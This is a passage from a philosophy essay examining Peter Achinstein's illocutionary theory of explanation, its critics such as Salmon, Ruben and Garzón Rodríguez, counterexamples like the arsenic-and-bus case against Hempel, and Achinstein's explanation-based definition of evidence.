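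Mellor's complaint comes back in another form, though. If "the reason the tides occur" means "what explains the tides", then understanding why they occur is knowing what explains them, and the definition seems circular. Achinstein can reply that he is defining the *act* of explaining, and that a person can know why the tides occur even if nobody has ever performed that act, because she might have worked it out alone. So he doesn't define the act in terms of itself, but he does assume that some answers to a why-question are correct and others aren't. Hempel and Woodward each tried to say what makes an answer correct, and the definition of the act doesn't replace their work.

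### The same proposition in different acts

Most theorists look for a special kind of information that explanations contain. Nickel treats Achinstein as an exception, because Achinstein analyses explanation in terms of a special kind of speech act that isn't equivalent to expressing a special kind of information.

The earlier sentence about ice on the road, written out as a complete answer, is "The reason the car hit the wall is that there was ice on the road." A police officer uses it to explain the crash to the car's owner, the driver's lawyer uses it as an excuse, and a resident uses it to complain to the council, which already knows why the car crashed.

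From cases like these, we can argue that an explanation is more than a proposition:

1. The officer's explanation, the lawyer's excuse and the resident's complaint all have the same proposition as their content.
2. If each of them simply *were* that proposition, the officer's explanation would be the very same thing as the resident's complaint.
3. But the officer didn't complain about anything, and the resident wasn't trying to make the crash understandable to a council that already understood it.
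4. So the explanation isn't simply the proposition.

Adding more premises doesn't help. If the officer had produced a full argument from the car's speed and the laws of friction, the resident could have used the same argument. So this reasoning also counts against Hempel's view that an explanation is an argument.

This argument is less conclusive than it looks. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, also denies that an explanation is the same as a proposition, and says it is an answer. He compares the difference to the one between a son and a man: every son is a man, but to call someone a son is to relate him to his parents. Calling a proposition an explanation may likewise only describe how it is used, so there may be just one proposition here, which is an explanation when the officer uses it and a complaint when the resident does. This still supports Achinstein's main claim,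 that nobody can tell whether something is an explanation from the proposition alone, but it doesn't show that the explanation and the complaint are different things. Some writers think they are, and *Reasons* mentions the view that two products of speech can be distinct, and be judged by different standards, even when their logical structure is identical.

### The ordered pair

Achinstein's own solution is to build the act into the product. On his view an explanation is an ordered pair, meaning two items in a fixed order. One item is a proposition and the other is a type of act. Garzón Rodríguez gives Achinstein's example, the explanation of the tides by the Moon's gravity:

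(The tides occur because of the gravitational pull of the Moon; explaining why the tides occur)

In general, E is an explanation of q if and only if Q is a content-question and E is an ordered pair whose first member is a complete content-giving proposition with respect to Q and whose second member is the act-type of explaining q. An act-type *a* is the type of act of explaining q if and only if, for every speaker S,

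S performs an act of type *a* if and only if there is some u such that S explains q by uttering u.

This brings the speaker into the definition of the product. We can't define the second member of the pair without using the phrase "S explains q by uttering u", and the three conditions on that phrase are all about what S intends and believes. Achinstein relies on this in his 1984 paper to argue that his theory is pragmatic and van Fraassen's isn't.

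The second member of the pair is a *type* of act, so nobody needs to have performed one. A chess opening is a sequence of moves whether or not anyone has played it, and the pair for the tides was likewise an explanation of them before anyone thought of the Moon as their cause. This lets Achinstein say, as everyone does, that a disease can have an explanation nobody has found yet. An explanation also doesn't have to be correct. Galileo's proposition about the Earth's motions, paired with the same act-type, is another explanation of the tides, though a false one.

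Garzón Rodríguez doubts that the second member serves a purpose. Achinstein says it distinguishes explanations from other products of speech, whose second member would be a different type of act. But Achinstein allows people to explain why something happened, when it happened, what a word means and much else. Garzón Rodríguez therefore can't imagine what other types of act could be paired with an explanatory proposition, and he complains that Achinstein gives no example.

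The resident who writes to the council, for example, expresses a complete content-giving proposition about why the car hit the wall, but the act paired with it is complaining. A council official might concede in his reply that the car crashed because of the ice, or a friend might remind her of it. None of these speakers is trying to make the crash understandable, so the pairs are different.

Garzón Rodríguez's objection is stronger when the other act is informing. If the police officer tells the car's owner why it hit the wall, he wants her to know that his answer is correct, and knowing this is what Achinstein means by understanding. It is hard to see what else he would have to do to explain it to her. Achinstein could accept that informing someone why a thing happened is one way of explaining it. That is plausible for icy roads, but less plausible for the physicist who tells a stranger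 that the Higgs field gives the electron its mass and then walks off. We would say she told him why electrons have mass, but many of us would hesitate to say she explained it.

### Explaining by accident

A train stops between stations. A passenger rings his wife and says, "There's a cow on the line, so I'll be late." The others in the carriage overhear him and now know why the train has stopped. He has explained to his wife why he will be late, but has he also explained to the other passengers why the train stopped?

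On Achinstein's account, he hasn't explained the delay to the passengers, because he wasn't trying to make it understandable to them. If asked later who explained it to them, most of the passengers would have said that nobody did and that they overheard it. Achinstein's account gives the same result for Gaszczyk's example of a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding the subject. Her pupils may learn a good deal, but she arguably doesn't intend to perform any particular speech act, so she is merely uttering meaningful sentences.

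But they might also say "His phone call explained why we had stopped", just as a detective might say that a letter explains a man's disappearance. Achinstein needs to account for this. Garzón Rodríguez quotes a helpful suggestion from the 1984 paper, that we might take "account A explains fact X" to mean that some kind of speaker explains, or could explain, X to some kind of audience by stating A. On this reading, although the man himself hasn't explained the delay, his phone call does, because anyone who heard it could explain the delay to someone else.

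Other philosophers define explaining by its effect on the audience. For Shahvisi (2017), explaining is a perlocutionary act, like persuading. A person finds something surprising because of what she already assumes, and an explanation has occurred when she has revised those assumptions so that it no longer surprises her. On this view, the man on the phone did explain the delay to the carriage. A parent who tells a frightened child that thunder is only the clouds bumping into each other also seems to explain the thunder, provided that the child believes it. Achinstein would not count this as explaining, because the parent knows it is false.

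Sintonen's account lies between these two. His basic sentence is "S explained to H why E by uttering u", which includes the hearer, H, as Achinstein's does not. Like Achinstein, he begins with a speaker who intends the hearer to understand. But he adds that the words must tell H something new, be the right type of answer, be to the point, and state something that E really depends on. They must also leave H knowing why E, so a lecturer whose students still don't understand the tides has not explained the tides to them.

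Ordinary usage gives some support to both Achinstein and Sintonen. "I've explained it three times and they still don't get it" is an ordinary complaint from a teacher, but it would be a contradiction if explaining required success. This is good evidence for Achinstein, and it fits Austin's classification of "explain" as an illocutionary verb. Sintonen's condition also has the odd result that whether a teacher explained the tides to a pupil depends on whether the pupil was paying attention. On the other hand, a pupil may say "You haven't explained it to me" when the teacher has plainly tried. She may mean only that he hasn't explained it well enough, but she may also mean that his attempt didn't count as explaining it, which would support Sintonen.

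Examinations are a problem for both accounts. A student who explains the tides in an oral exam tells the examiner nothing new, so she fails Sintonen's conditions. She also seems to fail Achinstein's, because she aims to show that she knows the answer, not to improve the examiner's understanding. Achinstein might reply that she intends to make the tides *understandable*, which is different from getting the examiner to understand them. She is trying to give an answer that someone who didn't know could learn from. This reply seems right for most students, since examiners often ask for such answers.

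### Speakers who don't believe what they say

Gaszczyk raises a harder problem for the belief condition with the example of Stella, an expert on the theory of evolution who teaches it at a university. Stella is a creationist and thinks the theory is false, but she considers it her duty to teach the best-supported science. She gives the same lectures as her colleague Jane, who believes the theory, and her students come to understand evolution as well as Jane's do.

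If Stella says that humans resemble the great apes because they share a common ancestor, she doesn't believe that this correctly answers why they resemble each other, so on Achinstein's conditions she hasn't explained it. One could say that she is answering a different question, about how the *theory* accounts for the resemblance, and that she does believe her answer to that. Gaszczyk considers this reply and finds it unsatisfactory. It fits some of what she does, because she would presumably agree if a student asked whether she was only describing the theory. But her students take her to be talking about apes and learn about apes from her.

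Gaszczyk reaches a different verdict on what Achinstein should say about Stella because he turns Achinstein's definition into a norm, or rule: one must explain something only if one intends to produce understanding of it. Stella intends this, so she satisfies the norm. But breaking a rule is different from failing a definition. Timothy Williamson, whose work on assertion Gaszczyk follows, observed that a player who breaks a rule of a game doesn't thereby stop playing it. Similarly, if belief in one's answer were only a rule, Stella would still be explaining evolution, though somewhat improperly. On Achinstein's definition she isn't explaining it at all, which is difficult to accept when her lectures are word for word the same as Jane's.

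Teachers who simplify are much more common than creationists who teach evolution. Gaszczyk describes a popular series of videos in which an expert explains one subject to five people, beginning with a child and ending with another expert. When talking to children, the experts leave things out and sometimes say things they believe to be false. Gaszczyk thinks the children still gain some understanding and the experts do nothing improper, and therefore drops the requirement of truth. On this view, an explanation is proper if it puts the audience in a position to understand, and what they then understand may be partly false.

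Achinstein can deal with some of these cases. An expert who tells a child that an atom is a bit like a solar system believes it, since the comparison is true. She can also leave out the mathematics, because an instruction can call for an answer without any. But an instruction can't make a false answer correct. If she says flatly that electrons go round the nucleus in circles, knowing that they don't, she fails the belief condition. Achinstein would have to say that she is preparing the child for a later explanation. Some teachers would describe their work that way, but most people wouldn't describe the video that way.

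### Explaining to oneself

Achinstein's conditions don't mention an audience, so they don't explicitly rule out explaining something to oneself, and people talk as if they do explain things to themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts views like his, which stress communication between two people, with an approach from cognitive science that treats explaining as a process in a single mind that produces or uses a mental representation.

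On Achinstein's conditions, finding an explanation for oneself is not the same as explaining. A woman might look at a blocked sink and mutter to herself until she sees why the water won't drain. For most of this time she isn't explaining, because she has no answer that she believes to be correct. Once she sees the answer, she believes it, but she also knows it, and saying it aloud can't produce knowledge she already has. Excluding this case is no great loss, because working something out and telling someone about it are different activities, and a psychologist can study the first without calling it explaining.

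A few cases do pass. The woman may write "Sink blocked by coffee grounds" on a note because she expects to forget the reason before it happens again. She is then explaining it to her future self, who will need to be told much as another person would. A student may believe a textbook's answer without being sure enough of it to know that it is correct. If she goes through it aloud, step by step, to satisfy herself that it is correct, she may come to know that it is.

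## Correct explanations, good explanations, and whether a general model is possible

For Achinstein, an explanation is a proposition paired with the act of explaining something, and it is correct if the proposition is true. Since the truth of the proposition doesn't depend on who states it, neither does the correctness of the explanation. Whether the explanation is good, however, depends on whom it is for.

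### Good for whom

Achinstein judges how good an explanation is by the instructions it follows. An explainer should follow instructions that suit the audience, and Salmon reports the conditions for this. Where q is what someone wants explained and Q is the question about it, the conditions are roughly these:

- The audience doesn't yet understand q in a way that satisfies the instructions.
- Some answer to Q satisfies them, and giving that answer will enable the audience to understand q in that way.
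- The audience is interested in understanding q in that way.
- Understanding q in that way would be valuable for the audience.

It is also enough if the explainer can reasonably believe all this. A lecturer who has every reason to think that her students know nothing about the tides has not chosen badly, even if they studied the subject last week.

In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein supports his view with an example from physics. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden had fired alpha particles at metal and found that a few bounced back. J. J. Thomson had proposed in 1904 that an atom's positive charge is spread throughout the atom, but charge as thin as that could not turn a fast particle round. Ernest Rutherford explained the result in 1911 by supposing that the atom has a large charge concentrated at its centre. He derived that the number of particles reaching a small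 screen at a fixed distance is proportional to

1 / sin⁴(φ/2),

where φ is the angle through which the particles have turned. This is 16 at 60 degrees and about 1.78 at 120 degrees, so nine times as many particles should arrive at 60 degrees as at 120.

This was a good explanation for physicists in 1911, who wanted to know what inside the atom could do this and could test the answer by counting particles. It would be a bad one for a class of twelve-year-olds, who couldn't follow the formula, although if it is correct, it is correct for them too.

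Achinstein also argues from historical cases that no set of instructions suits every scientific inquiry. He treats Hempel's requirement that an explanation include a law as only one possible instruction among others, such as stating a cause or describing what happens on a scale too small to see.

Hempel could accept all of this, since he meant his conditions to define explanation, not to advise lecturers on what to say. The historical cases may show that no single requirement determines what scientists should tell each other, but a single requirement could still determine which explanations are correct.

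### Weakly and strongly pragmatic

Achinstein uses the same distinction to clarify what it means to call explanation pragmatic. He considers explanation-sentences, which contain "explains" or "explanation". According to Garzón Rodríguez, he begins with a criterion from Hempel. A sentence is pragmatic if it mentions an explainer or an audience, or if we have to mention one to say what would make the sentence true. "Galileo explained the tides to his readers" is pragmatic by this criterion because it mentions both. On Achinstein's theory, "E is an explanation of q" also qualifies, even though it mentions neither, because we can't say what makes it true without talking about speakers and their intentions.

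He then calls the sentence strongly pragmatic if its truth can change with the person who gives or receives the explanation. If it meets Hempel's criterion but its truth can't change in this way, he calls it weakly pragmatic. "Rutherford's account is a good explanation of the scattering" is strongly pragmatic, since it is true for the physicists and false for the children. The same sentence with "correct" in place of "good" is only weakly pragmatic.

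By this standard, he argues, van Fraassen's theory isn't pragmatic at all. One example is the American flag that still flew over Fort McHenry after the British attacked it by night in 1814. Someone might say that the failure of the attack explains why the flag is still there. Van Fraassen would add the contrast class (this flag rather than the British one) and the relevance relation (the events that led up to its being there). With these added, the sentence is complete, and neither it nor its truth conditions mention an explainer or an audience.

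Van Fraassen's tests for a good answer also require a body of background knowledge and a list of rival answers. The interests and beliefs of the people in the conversation help to determine both, but we can write the background knowledge and the rival answers into the sentence too. Similarly, "It's raining" usually means that it is raining where the speaker is, but "It rained in Baltimore at noon on 3 May" is true or false whoever says it. Achinstein points out that Hempel's statistical explanations are also relative to background knowledge, and this doesn't make Hempel's model pragmatic.

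Van Fraassen could reply that by "pragmatic" he means only that context determines which question someone is asking. To that extent, the dispute is about the meaning of a word. But Achinstein is right that once the question is fixed, van Fraassen's theory gives speakers no more of a role than Hempel's does.

Garzón Rodríguez turns the argument against Achinstein. He says Hempel could concede that every explanation is meant for somebody, and that a full account of any explanation-sentence will therefore mention explainers. But if changing the explainer or the audience never changes whether the sentence is true, mentioning them adds nothing to the account. "Weakly pragmatic" would then be another name for what Hempel called non-pragmatic, and Hempel's original distinction would survive.

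This is a good defence of Hempel, but it is too strong to say that such a reference adds nothing. We can't say what a legal move in chess is without mentioning players who take turns, although a move's legality doesn't depend on who the players are. An account that left the players out would miss part of what chess is. Similarly, Achinstein's theory may tell us something about what explanations are even if explainers make no difference to which ones are correct. But Hempel's models are about correctness, and a theory that is only weakly pragmatic about correctness gives him no reason to abandon them. Achinstein needed a separate argument against the models, and the best-known example in that argument is about a poisoning.

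### The arsenic and the bus

Jones eats a pound of arsenic at noon. Suppose that nobody survives this for more than a day. We can then argue as follows:

- Everyone who eats a pound of arsenic dies within 24 hours.
- Jones ate a pound of arsenic at noon.
- So Jones died within 24 hours of noon.

But soon after his meal, a bus ran Jones over and killed him before the arsenic could. Both premises are still true, the conclusion follows from them, and it wouldn't follow without the law. So the argument meets Hempel's conditions for a deductive-nomological explanation, but the arsenic doesn't explain why Jones died.

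Bird, in *Explanation and Laws*, compares Jones with Smith, who also ate arsenic and whose death the arsenic does explain. The two arguments are identical except for the name. This makes the case harder for Hempel than the one about the man who takes birth control pills. In that case the problem seems to be the general premise, which mentions something irrelevant, and we might hope to find a rule that excludes such premises. But we can't exclude the law about arsenic, because we need it to explain Smith's death.

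David-Hillel Ruben (1990), in *Explaining Explanation*, shows that it does not help to add "other things being equal" to the law and say that other things were not equal for Jones. Such a clause protects a law from apparent exceptions. An apparent exception to this law would have to be someone who ate arsenic and survived the day, but Jones dies within a day, as the law predicts. For the same reason, anyone who saw Jones eat the arsenic could have correctly predicted his death, with excellent grounds. Ruben takes this as further evidence that a successful prediction may explain nothing.

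Another response is to describe the death more precisely. The law about arsenic doesn't imply that Jones died of a crushed chest, so it can't be used to explain that. But we also want to know why he died at all. And a more precise description may not distinguish two causes that leave the same traces, as when a man swallows a cyanide capsule and dies from cyanide gas before the capsule dissolves.

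Probabilities don't distinguish the two causes either. Ruben supposes that a pound of arsenic and a large, fast bus each give a person a 98 per cent chance of dying. The probability of death is then the same for both, but the correct explanation of Jones's death depends on which one killed him.

### The argument against models

In *Can There Be a Model of Explanation?* (1981) and his 1983 book, Achinstein argues that such cases reveal a conflict between two demands that proponents of models of explanation want to satisfy.

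He calls one the no-entailment-by-singular-sentence requirement. A singular sentence is about a particular thing or event, such as Jones or his lunch. Under this requirement, no singular sentence or set of singular sentences in the explanans may entail the explanandum. This rules out explaining the expansion of some soap bubbles by saying that they expanded and then receded. It also ensures that the laws are needed.

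The other is the a priori requirement. We have to investigate the world to find out whether the explanans is true, but once we know that it is, we should be able to tell without further observation whether it correctly explains the explanandum. In Hempel's model, for example, we check that the argument is valid and that it needs the law. Salmon explains the appeal of this by saying that Hempel and Oppenheim wanted conditions under which we may say "The reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy". They meant us to be able to apply the conditions without first knowing whether that sentence is true.

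We can set out the argument in steps:

1. An adequate model must accept the arsenic as a correct explanation of Smith's death and reject it as an explanation of Jones's.
2. In both cases it is true that the man ate a pound of arsenic, that everyone who does so dies within a day, and that he died within a day.
3. So these truths don't determine whether the arsenic explains the death. We also have to know whether the arsenic killed him, and only further investigation can tell us that.
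4. Either the explanans contains this further information or it doesn't.
5. If it doesn't, we have to make further observations after establishing that the explanans is true. The model then violates the a priori requirement.
6. If it does, it contains a sentence such as "Smith's eating arsenic caused his death". This is a singular sentence, and it entails by itself that Smith died. The model then violates the no-entailment requirement.
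7. So no adequate model satisfies both requirements.

Step 6 is the most doubtful, because there may be other ways to add the information, such as describing what the arsenic did in the body. Suppose it entered Smith's blood by one o'clock, damaged his organs by six and stopped his heart at nine. Jones had died long before six, so the corresponding account of his death would contain a false premise. But a bus could also hit somebody at five to nine, after the damage and before the arsenic could stop the heart. We could add more stages, but a bus could always hit the person after the last one, unless the last stage is the death itself, in which case a singular premise again entails the explanandum.

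A more promising idea is to put the causal claim into the law. Suppose the law is that eating a pound of arsenic *kills* a person within 24 hours, unless something else kills them first. To derive Jones's death, we would need to add that nothing else killed him first, which is false.

Ruben considers a version of this idea and gives two reasons why it can't help Hempel. First, Hempel's laws are plain generalisations that don't contain words like "kills" or "causes". That is a good reason, since Hempel wanted to analyse causation in terms of laws. Second, such a law explains why the arsenic *caused* Jones's death, and Hempel can't assume that whatever explains this also explains why Jones died. Ruben relies here on Peter Lipton, who observed that on Hempel's model an explanation of one fact need not explain everything that follows from it. That is true in general, but here we can derive the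 death directly from the same premises, and the derivation still needs the law.

A philosopher who allows causal words in laws therefore seems able to satisfy both requirements, at least in this case. The singular premises, that Smith ate the arsenic and that nothing else killed him first, don't together entail that he died. But if they and the law are true, we can conclude without further observation that the arsenic killed him. So Achinstein's argument is much stronger against Hempel, who couldn't use such laws, than against every possible model. However, the model then depends on the word "kills" and includes no account of what it is for arsenic to kill someone.

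### What a causal theory can give up

It isn't enough to require that the explanans mention the actual cause. Ruben describes a counterexample from Timothy McCarthy. Someone drops an object into a bucket of black paint, and it turns black. Henry is a crow. Now consider this argument:

- All crows are black.
- Anything that turns the colour of something black turns black.
- Someone dropped the object into the paint, and Henry is a crow.
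- Either nobody dropped the object into the paint, or it turned the colour of Henry.
- So the object turned black.

The premises are true and the argument is valid. It depends on both the law about crows and the statement of the cause, that someone dropped the object into the paint. Yet it doesn't explain why the object turned black, because its inference from the paint to the colour relies on a claim about a crow.

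Ruben concludes that a premise must state that one event *caused* the other, or use an equivalent such as "because". He accepts that this premise entails the explanandum by itself, without a law, and so he gives up the no-entailment requirement. This is reasonable, because "The bus caused Jones's death" is not circular in the way the statement about the soap bubbles is. It states that Jones died and also what killed him.

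A causal theorist can instead keep the law and give up the a priori requirement. On this view, the explanans must describe a real cause, and scientists have to find out whether it does. Salmon more or less takes this position. Although he had spent years on his statistical-relevance model, he agrees with Achinstein that no model of the traditional kind can succeed. He thinks an adequate explanation identifies the mechanisms that produced the event, and that we can't know a priori what kinds of mechanism there are.

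Salmon's point is more general than Achinstein's. We might know every kind of mechanism in the world and still have to find out whether the arsenic or the bus killed Jones. But both points imply that we can't tell by logic alone which explanations are correct.

Giving up the a priori requirement doesn't make a theory empty. On a simple version of Woodward's theory, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. This seems to fail for Jones, because he would still have died within a day if someone had stopped the bus. Woodward deals with such cases by holding other factors as they actually were. The arsenic never actually stopped Jones's heart. If we hold that fixed and take away the bus, he lives. If we hold the collision fixed and take away the arsenic, he still dies, so the theory counts the bus as the cause of his death and not the arsenic.

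Reaching this answer requires knowing how far the arsenic had got, which may take an autopsy. The theory, however, specifies what the pathologist should look for and why it matters. Achinstein's argument is a serious objection to any model that has to work without such information. But a causal theory may still provide a model for explanations of events, if the model only has to state in general terms what makes them correct.

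### What makes an explanation correct

Some critics think Achinstein himself owes such an account. In his theory, "The reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" is a correct explanation if it is true. Salmon finds this "seriously question-begging". He wants to know what relation between Nero's happiness and his fiddling makes the sentence true, and how it differs from the relation between Caesar's assassination and Nero's fiddling. Achinstein anticipated the objection in his 1983 book, but his answer didn't convince Salmon.

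Later reviewers have made similar complaints. In *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science*, Newman (2012) says that Achinstein leaves the explanatory relation almost undefined. Achinstein holds that two facts have this relation if one correctly explains the other or something else correctly explains both, but he doesn't say what a correct explanation looks like. Jarrett Leplin agrees in his review of *Philosophy of Science Matters*, a 2011 volume of essays on Achinstein. He allows that Achinstein says a great deal about relevance and the pragmatics of explanation, but thinks all of it depends on our already understanding the explanatory relation.

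In that volume, Nancy Cartwright defends Achinstein. As Leplin reports her view, we know an explanation when we see one, and when we expect to find one but don't, the reasons are empirical. Jones's case supports her, because anyone who knows what happened can see without a theory that the bus explains his death. Philosophers could use the case against Hempel only because they could all see this. Any theory of correct explanation would have to agree with such judgements, so they can't depend on the theory.

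But people don't always agree when they see a proposed explanation. Lange and Strevens disagree about whether the explanation in the strawberry case is causal, and van Fraassen and Salmon disagree about whether a tower's shadow can explain its height. They agree about the facts of each case but not about which relations between facts are explanatory, so looking at the cases again won't settle the disagreement.

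Achinstein's best defence is his argument against models. If no formal test can separate Smith's case from Jones's, we can hardly blame him for not supplying one. This answers part of Salmon's objection, since Salmon compares Achinstein unfavourably with Hempel, whose test fails. But Woodward's theory, which isn't a formal test either, gives a reason why the bus explains Jones's death and the arsenic doesn't. The argument against models doesn't excuse Achinstein from giving a reason of that kind.

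### Causes and background conditions

Even when people agree about which factors led to an event, they may disagree about which of them to call its cause. A match lights because someone struck it and because there was oxygen in the room, but we usually call the striking the cause and the oxygen a background condition. Achinstein thinks context decides which factors are causes and which are background conditions, but not whether a factor is either one.

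Leplin tests this view with the example of a soldier who dies because the pilot of the rescue helicopter is drunk and doesn't reach him in time to save him. The pilot's drinking is a good explanation of the death at a court martial, but it seems a very poor one at an autopsy, where the pathologist is examining the wound. Leplin asks how bad an explanation can get before it is no longer an explanation.

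Achinstein can answer that if the soldier died partly because the pilot was drunk, that is as true in the mortuary as it is in the courtroom. The pathologist leaves it out of her report because she has been told to state a medical cause. This seems right. If she wrote that the pilot had been drunk, her statement would be true, though it wouldn't belong in that report.

James Woodward argued in the 2011 volume that context has less influence than this suggests. According to Leplin, he holds that two objective features strongly affect, but don't fully determine, which factors people pick out as causes. One is stability, meaning roughly that the factor would still have led to the effect if many other circumstances had been different. A severe wound would kill an untreated soldier in most circumstances, but a pilot's drinking leads to a soldier's death only if there is a wounded soldier, no second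 helicopter, and so on. The other is specificity, which a factor has if different states of it go with different states of the effect. A radio's tuning dial determines which station we hear, whereas the plug determines only whether we hear anything.

According to Leplin, Achinstein answers that some causes are unstable. For example, a pill may cause a side effect only under unstable conditions. This would refute the claim that causes are always stable, but Woodward claims only that stability has a strong influence. The court martial poses a similarly limited problem for him, since it blames the less stable factor.

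Woodward is probably right that the choice isn't arbitrary. People have good reason to look for stable causes, because these are more useful for prediction and control. But prediction and control are interests, though very common ones, and a court that wants to know who is responsible has a different interest. So Achinstein can accept that stability is objective and still say that the purpose of an inquiry determines how much stability matters.

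### The theory's reception

Achinstein reprinted three papers on his theory in *Evidence, explanation, and realism* (2010), including *Can There Be a Model of Explanation?*. One reviewer of the collection wrote in 2011 that his work on explanation was no longer influential, largely because of criticisms of it. The reviewer wished Achinstein had added a note explaining why he thought the theory was still defensible. The reviews of *Philosophy of Science Matters* also suggest that interest had shifted to other topics. Leplin groups Achinstein's contributions under evidence, induction and realism, and discusses explanation only in passing. Newman mentions explanation mainly in connection with evidence.

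Other evidence suggests some interest in Achinstein's work. Ruben wrote in 1990 that it was perhaps the greatest single influence on his thinking. The 2011 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* had no section on pragmatic theories, but its successor has one. The PhilArchive database lists 17 works that cite *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, including a 2020 chapter on explanation in metaphysics, a 2023 article by Chris Daly on the same subject and a 2024 chapter on how scientific models explain. Some of these citations may be critical, though, and 17 is not many for a four-decade-old paper.

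The recent work that draws most on Achinstein is about the act of explaining. Gaszczyk bases a rule for explainers on Achinstein's definition of that act, and Sovrano and Vitali use the theory to design software that explains things to its users. Neither project needs an account of what makes an explanation correct, the part of the theory that critics have found weakest.

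## How explanation differs from evidence

Achinstein also defined evidence in terms of correct explanation, and critics have discussed this definition more than his theory of explaining. The definition is surprising because a fact can be excellent evidence for something without explaining it.

### Two kinds of why-question

Hempel pointed out that people use "why" to ask for two different things. Someone who asks "Why did Hitler go to war against Russia?" takes it for granted that he did and wants an explanation. But suppose a forecaster says that Hurricane Delia will veer out into the Atlantic, and someone asks, "Why should that be so?" The hurricane hasn't veered yet and may never do so, so this person wants reasons to believe the forecast. Hempel called such questions reason-seeking, or epistemic.

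An astronomer who says that a distant galaxy is moving away from ours may face both questions. If someone asks why we should believe her, she can cite the galaxy's red shift, which means that the lines in its spectrum have longer wavelengths than the same lines in a laboratory. Suppose that a line at 500 nanometres in the laboratory is at 505 in the galaxy's light. If the galaxy's motion causes the shift, and the galaxy is much slower than light, which travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second, its speed is

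(505 − 500) / 500 × 300,000 = 3,000 kilometres a second.

A galaxy's red shift is strong evidence that the galaxy is receding, but it doesn't explain why. The red shift doesn't cause the galaxy to recede, just as a falling barometer doesn't cause a storm. To explain why the galaxy is receding, an astronomer would have to cite the expansion of the universe.

In Hempel's example, measurements of the Earth's magnetic field can show that its direction varies over the day and over the centuries, but they don't explain why. Many tests on heated metals give us good reason to expect the next wire's resistance to rise when we heat it, but they don't explain the rise either. Hempel thought this was because the test results don't include a law. That can't be the whole reason, since a falling barometer doesn't explain a storm even if we add the law that storms follow falling barometers.

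A possible explanation may also have little or no evidence for it. In his 1930s lecture *Possible Worlds*, the astronomer Edwin Hubble considered two explanations of the red shift. Either the galaxies are rapidly receding, or some unknown reaction between light and the medium it travels through reddens the light on its way to us. The second would explain the red shift if it were true, but that was no evidence that such a reaction takes place. Hubble therefore looked for a test. A rapidly receding galaxy should appear fainter than a stationary one at the same distance.

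Hempel still saw a connection between the two kinds of question. He thought that a good answer to "Why did it happen?" always gives us grounds for believing that it happened, even though we seldom need them. This claim follows from his view that an explanation shows the event was to be expected, but it fails if physicists can explain improbable events such as the decay of a particular uranium nucleus. Achinstein proposed instead that some correct explanation has to link evidence to what it is evidence for, though the evidence itself doesn't have to provide that explanation.

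### John, Mary and the lottery

Achinstein arrived at this view by criticising a simpler one, common among Bayesians, who use probability theory to study how evidence affects belief. On the simpler view, a fact *e* is evidence for a hypothesis *h* if *e* raises the probability of *h*.

Suppose that 1,000 people, including John and Mary, have signed up for a lottery, and we think each has the same 0.1 per cent chance of winning. Then we learn that the organisers have issued only 100 tickets, and that John has one and Mary has the other 99. John's chance has risen to 1 per cent, so on the simpler view we have evidence that he will win. Most people would say instead that we have evidence that Mary will win, because her chance has risen to 99 per cent.

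Achinstein concludes that *e* is evidence for *h* only if the probability of *h* given *e* is more than 1/2. In his view, evidence for a claim is a good reason to believe it, and a good reason to believe a claim can't also be a good reason to believe it's false. If a probability of 1/2 were enough, the fact that someone is tossing a fair coin could be evidence both that it will land heads and that it won't.

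Not everyone accepts this. According to Teira, Sherrilyn Roush defended the simpler view in *Scientific Evidence*, a 2005 volume that Achinstein edited. A 2011 reviewer of Achinstein's collected papers suggested that the news about the tickets might be exceedingly weak evidence that John will win and very strong evidence that Mary will. This reply is reasonable, since people do speak of weak evidence, but it is hard to imagine anyone offering John's single ticket as even weak evidence that he will beat Mary.

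High probability isn't enough for evidence either. A man who takes birth control pills is certain not to become pregnant, but his taking them isn't evidence that he won't. According to Achinstein, this is because there is no explanatory connection between the pills and the outcome.

### Four concepts of evidence

An explanatory connection holds between *h* and *e* if either correctly explains the other or something else correctly explains both. *A Tool-Based View of Theories of Evidence* (Huang 2019) illustrates the three possibilities. The hypothesis that smoking causes lung cancer explains why the two are correlated. A man's heart having stopped explains why he is dead. If a coin has landed heads 100 times in a row, a strong bias may explain both those results and its landing heads on the next toss.

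Achinstein uses this notion to define what he calls veridical evidence. Let *b* be background information. As Newman sets out the definition, *e* is veridical evidence for *h*, given *b*, if and only if:

1. Given *e* and *b*, the probability that there is an explanatory connection between *h* and *e* is more than 1/2.
2. The hypothesis is true, and so are *e* and *b*.
3. The truth of *h* doesn't follow logically from *e*; in other words, *e* doesn't entail it.
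4. The explanatory connection really exists and isn't merely probable.

For potential evidence, the first and third conditions still apply and *e* and *b* must be true, but *h* may be false and the connection need not exist.

In Achinstein's example, a man called Sam has spots on his belly, and on Monday his doctor takes them as evidence of measles. On Friday tests show that he instead has a rare virus, which causes 1 per cent of cases of such spots. If measles causes the other 99 per cent, it was very probable on Monday that Sam had measles and that this explained his spots. The spots were therefore potential evidence of measles, and still are, but they were never veridical evidence of it, because Sam didn't have measles.

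Two further concepts depend on what people know or believe. Something is epistemic-situation evidence for *h* if anyone with the information available in a given situation would be justified in believing that it is veridical evidence for *h*. Sam's spots met this condition on Monday but not on Friday. Something is subjective evidence for a person or community if they believe it is veridical evidence, whether or not they are justified. Huang's example is people in a courtroom who conclude from a previous conviction that the accused is guilty.

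The first condition in the definition is stricter than it may look. If *h* is false, nothing can correctly explain it and it can't correctly explain anything, so an explanatory connection requires *h* to be true. It follows that

P(connection | e and b) = P(h | e and b) × P(connection | h, e and b).

Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with a certain kind of cough have a cold, and that the cold explains the cough in 60 per cent of those patients, while the rest cough because they smoke. The probability of an explanatory connection is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Because this is below one half, the cough isn't evidence of a cold on Achinstein's definition. A doctor might reasonably disagree, since most patients with this cough have a cold.

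### Barometers, arsenic and birthdays

The definition correctly counts a falling barometer reading as evidence of a storm. Neither explains the other, but a drop in air pressure explains both. In an everyday example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Koplik spots are evidence of measles, and measles explains the spots. The spots are also evidence that the patient will have a fever, because measles explains both. The man's taking the pills isn't evidence that he won't become pregnant, because his sex explains why he won't, and nothing links this to his taking the pills.

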